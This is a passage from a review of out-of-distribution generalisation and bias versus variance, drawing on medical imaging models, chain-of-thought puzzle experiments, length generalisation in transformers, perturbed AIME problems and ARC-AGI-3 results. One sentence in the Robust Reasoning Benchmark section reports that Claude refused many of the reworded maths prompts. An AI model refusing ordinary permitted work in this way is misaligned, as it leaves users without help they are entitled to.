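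Two newer results, described earlier, help separate these explanations. Salaudeen and colleagues found many chest X-rays from another hospital system on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Reliance on spurious features can produce such a reversal, but differences in the mix of patients cannot easily do so. Aguilar and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of a tissue classifier's error at a new hospital came from differences in stain colour, which they could remove from the images without collecting more data.

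Medical studies therefore provide good evidence that models rely on features specific to a hospital, and some evidence that the resulting bias persists. The evidence for using simpler models is weaker. Stopping training early helped on tissue images from a new hospital, but a small network could probably learn to read a marker on an X-ray as easily as a large one. Cropping the marker out of the image, or training on hospitals with similar rates of pneumonia, addresses the cause more directly than simplifying the model.

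## Evidence from language models

Researchers who hold out a hospital or a chemical element know what the training data lacked. They rarely know this for a large language model, because developers train it on vast amounts of text and keep most of the details secret. A puzzle that looks new may closely resemble something in that text. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model can extrapolate, and a wrong answer does not show that the puzzle required extrapolation.

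Some studies train a small model on data that the researchers generated themselves, so that they know and control everything it has seen, but small models may behave differently from large ones. Other studies alter a familiar problem in a controlled way and check whether an already trained model still solves it. This tests the models that people use, but their training data remains unknown. None of the studies below splits error into squared bias and variance. Some do report how results differ between training runs, or which wrong answers the models give, and this sometimes shows whether bias or variance dominates.

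### Letter puzzles in a controlled setting

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In their puzzles, the model applies two operations in turn to a short string of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. If told to rotate and then shift APPL, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

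The researchers trained networks from scratch on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. The networks got every puzzle right on pairs from the training data. The table shows their results on new pairs made from operations they had already learned.

| Pairs in training | Pair in test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
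| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the networks performed the first operation correctly but then applied the wrong second operation. In a similar example, a network trained only on rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It rotated once, which gave UHFC, and then shifted, which gave HFCU. A second rotation would have restored HUSP.

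In the last two rows, the networks applied the operations in the order they had learned, and their answers were right only because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. The order does matter when shifting is paired with reversing the string, and when the researchers tested that pair, accuracy on the swapped order was 0%. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that chains of thought improve a model's accuracy but do not necessarily reflect what happens inside it.

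The errors in the first two rows are almost entirely bias. If a network always replaced the second operation with the other one, it would get a four-letter string (the length in most of the paper's examples) right only if each letter was 13 places from its neighbours, as in ANAN. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible strings meet this condition, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table. The reported accuracy, an average over three training runs, is therefore what one would expect if every run made the same substitution on every string.

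This bias also persisted as the networks grew. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The larger ones did better on puzzles close to the training data but failed in the same way on less familiar ones. Adding a little of the missing data helped much more than making the networks larger. The networks quickly learned a new pair when examples of it made up only 0.015% of the data in a further round of training.

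Changes in length caused similar failures. Networks trained on four-letter strings had 0% accuracy on strings of two, three, five or six letters. One network produced four letters when given five.

Some of these tests require information that the training data do not contain. In the hardest one, a network trains only on double rotations and must then shift twice, but no learner could know what the symbol for shifting means because it never occurred in training. Similarly, training only on four-letter strings is consistent with both "answer with as many letters as the question has" and "answer with four letters", even if people would guess the former. The new pairs of known operations are a fairer test of whether a network can reuse what it has learned.

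The paper also gives an upper limit on test error. Leaving out a term that shrinks with the amount of training data, it is

test error ≤ training error + 2B · TV

where B is the largest possible loss and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test puzzles never occur in training, TV is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible loss. It is then true of any model, good or bad, so the argument rests on the experiments.

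### Whether the result applies to large models

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a network with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He adds that applying fixed operations is computation, not reasoning, because it never requires noticing a mistake and trying something else. He also points out that the paper he criticizes makes no comparison with people, who often reason badly outside their own field.

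The current version of the paper partly addresses the objection about size. Besides the 3-billion-parameter networks, it includes two pre-trained language models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion), which the researchers trained further on the puzzles. On new pairs of known operations, Llama answered 8.5% correctly and Qwen 0.01%. Both scored 0% when the pair included a new operation.

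The models were also sensitive to noise in the question. When the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols at a rate of 5%, accuracy fell from 100% to 32% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, since a question with a missing letter may no longer contain the information needed to answer it.

However, 24,000 training steps on one narrow kind of puzzle may cause a large model to stop using skills it had before, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of narrow training than about the limits of a broadly trained model. The puzzles also allow only one approach, so they cannot show whether models that check and revise their work would fail in the same way. The comparison with people affects whether "mirage" is a fair description, but it does not change the finding that the errors are systematic.

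### Short training problems and long test problems

Length generalization means solving problems longer than any in the training data. Addition is a common test because the rule is the same at every length. To compute 57 + 68, a network has to pair the 7 with the 8 and the 5 with the 6, and carry a 1 from the units to the tens. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, finds matching digits partly through a position encoding, which is numerical information about each symbol's place in the sequence.

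A network trained on numbers with at most 40 digits has never used the encodings for positions that only longer numbers reach. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) points out that these encodings are out-of-distribution, and *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) also identifies unseen positions as a main obstacle. Every training run lacks the same information, so the runs tend to fail on the same long inputs. More examples with up to 40 digits would not help, since they contain no new positions.

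Changing the position encoding can remove much of this error. The method in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* draws the positions for each training example from a much wider range but keeps them in order. A five-digit number might get positions 12, 87, 140, 291 and 460 instead of 1 to 5, so training includes the high positions that long inputs use. In one task, a network trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols reached good accuracy on lengths from 41 to 500.

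Other networks encode only the distance between two symbols, or have no position encoding. They can still infer the order of the symbols because they process each one using only those before it. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) compared five options on tasks such as addition and copying, and found that one distance-based encoding and no encoding did best.

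The format of the data matters too. In normal notation, the first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the last column. For example, changing 4,998 + 1 to 4,999 + 1 changes the first digit of the answer from 4 to 5. If the digits come in reverse order, the network can compute each one from a single column and a single carry. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) combined a suitable encoding with a suitable format. Networks trained on numbers of up to 40 digits then added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. As with the sine and cosine coordinates described earlier, a different representation made the test inputs resemble the training data without adding longer examples.

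Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that no single position encoding works for every task. For each task, they trained 135 small transformers, covering every combination of nine position encodings, three network sizes and five random seeds. They trained the networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. A network succeeded if its accuracy, scaled so that chance is 0%, exceeded 90% at every size.

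Some networks learned to tell which of two symbols was more common at every input size tested. Only one of the 135 networks, a medium-sized one with no position encoding, succeeded at a task that required tracking brackets nested to any depth. None succeeded at binary addition, although Altabaa and colleagues cite other work that solved it with specially designed encodings. Finding the right encoding requires testing on long inputs, so these successes depend partly on information about the test distribution.

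The bracket task also shows how much the seed can matter, since four of the five networks with the successful design failed. If one run in five were always right on long inputs and the others were always wrong, bias would make up 80% of the error, as in the earlier example with colour and shape. This is only a rough illustration, because there were five seeds and the failed networks were probably right on some inputs.

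Some failures on long inputs have causes other than extrapolation. In binary addition, accuracy varied widely between seeds even when training and test inputs were the same size, and it improved with more data, which suggests variance without any distribution shift. On the task of deciding whether the number of ones was odd or even, networks trained on 65,536 examples of size 8 got only 50% to 59% of even their training data right.

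Pre-trained language models behaved differently from the small transformers. Without written reasoning, the five models that Altabaa and colleagues tested were reliable only on tasks such as checking whether a list contains a given item. With reasoning, GPT-5 (2025) solved most tasks up to size 128, though not binary addition. Writing out steps can turn one long problem into many short ones, each of which may resemble problems in the training data. GPT-5's results count against a fixed limit on length, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which lengths the model's training data covered.

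### Familiar problems with changed wording or rules

An altered problem is a good test of extrapolation only if the change leaves the difficulty about the same. Reordering the facts or adding an irrelevant sentence should make little difference to a careful reader, but larger numbers mean more work. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes earlier tests of all these kinds, mostly based on grade-school mathematics. Researchers who ran re-tests controlling for problems that appeared in the training data attributed part of the drop in accuracy to memorisation. Most of these tests date from 2024 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

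*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and tested eight models on the altered problems. The leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Refusals lower the score but are not failed attempts at the mathematics. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, average accuracy dropped by up to 54%, and some changes reduced it by 100%.

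Sensitivity to formatting therefore varies among language models. The leading models may have learned to ignore formatting, or their training data may have included similarly scrambled text. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

The same study gave models several unrelated problems to solve one after another. Open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later problems. These were no less familiar than the earlier ones, so a drop in accuracy can also come from how a model handles long text.

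*MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic instead of the wording. For example, a prompt might define "+" as multiplication, so that 3 + 4 is 12. The tested models, including one with 32 billion parameters, gave the standard answer (7 in this example) more often than random mistakes would explain, which is evidence of bias towards the relation they had learned.

More examples of the new rule did not remove this tendency. In one model, answers in an unusable format fell from 64% with no examples to 22% with 32 examples, but standard answers were also most common with 32 examples. The prompts stated the new rule, so a model that used the whole prompt could have answered correctly. In this respect, the standard meaning of "+" is a spurious feature, like the estate agency's name in the earlier example.

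### Which results separate bias from variance

As with image classifiers, accuracy alone is rarely enough to distinguish bias from variance. Distinguishing them requires the individual answers from each run, or at least accuracies so close to 0% that one run's correct answers could not have made up for another's errors.

| Study | What it reports | Evidence on bias and variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
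| Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy over three training runs, examples of errors | Almost all bias on new pairs of known operations |
| Altabaa and colleagues | Accuracy over five seeds | Some variance across seeds, no exact split |
| *MatheMagic* | Accuracy, share of answers that follow standard arithmetic | Some bias, amount unknown |
| *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* | Accuracy of finished models | None |

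Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model several times, and repeated answers from one trained model are no substitute, as explained earlier. Comparing models from different companies is an imperfect substitute because the models differ in design and may share much of their training data.

### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a test that is meant to be unfamiliar. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a series of moves. The games require no language or factual knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The test also measures how many actions a player needs.

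When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

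With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The table shows the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
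| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the adapter recovered 36 of the 37 points Astra had missed. Most of Astra's remaining errors on the Standard harness therefore came from how it kept track of earlier work, not from an inability to understand new games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Low scores on unfamiliar tasks can have causes other than distribution shift.

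Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. This criticism applies more to the 99.9% score than to the 62.7% score, which Astra reached without the adapter.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months is strong evidence against a fixed limit on what language models can do in such games. It does not rule out persistent bias, because Astra's training data may have included kinds of tasks that its predecessors' data lacked. ARC Prize also reports only one score per setting, so its results do not separate bias from variance.

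These scores could mean that Astra extrapolates better. ARC Prize keeps the games used for the scores private, and with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also wrote compact notes on the objects and rules of each game.

Tricks for particular games seem to transfer poorly. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. An entrant in the competition described by ARC Prize (2026) also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. Memorising the public games is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's result.

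Alternatively, the training distribution may now cover such tasks. A developer could have generated thousands of similar games after March and trained a model to explore them. The hidden games would still have new rules, but the model would have practised exploring small games and inferring their rules. Similarly, CLIP's broad web data may also have covered the kinds of drawings on which it succeeded. Both explanations may be partly right, since practice on many games could teach a method that also works elsewhere.

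The most direct way to separate them would be to train the same model with and without games of this type. If the score stayed high without those games, the model would be extrapolating. Only a developer could run this experiment.

Outsiders could instead build a series of games that gradually move away from the original format. The first might keep the format but use new rules, and later ones might have random outcomes or open-ended goals, which ARC Prize says its games lack. People would also have to play every version, to check that the games had not just become harder. If models fell far behind people as soon as the format changed, the September scores would probably reflect training on similar games. If models kept up, or fell behind only gradually, better extrapolation would be the more likely explanation.
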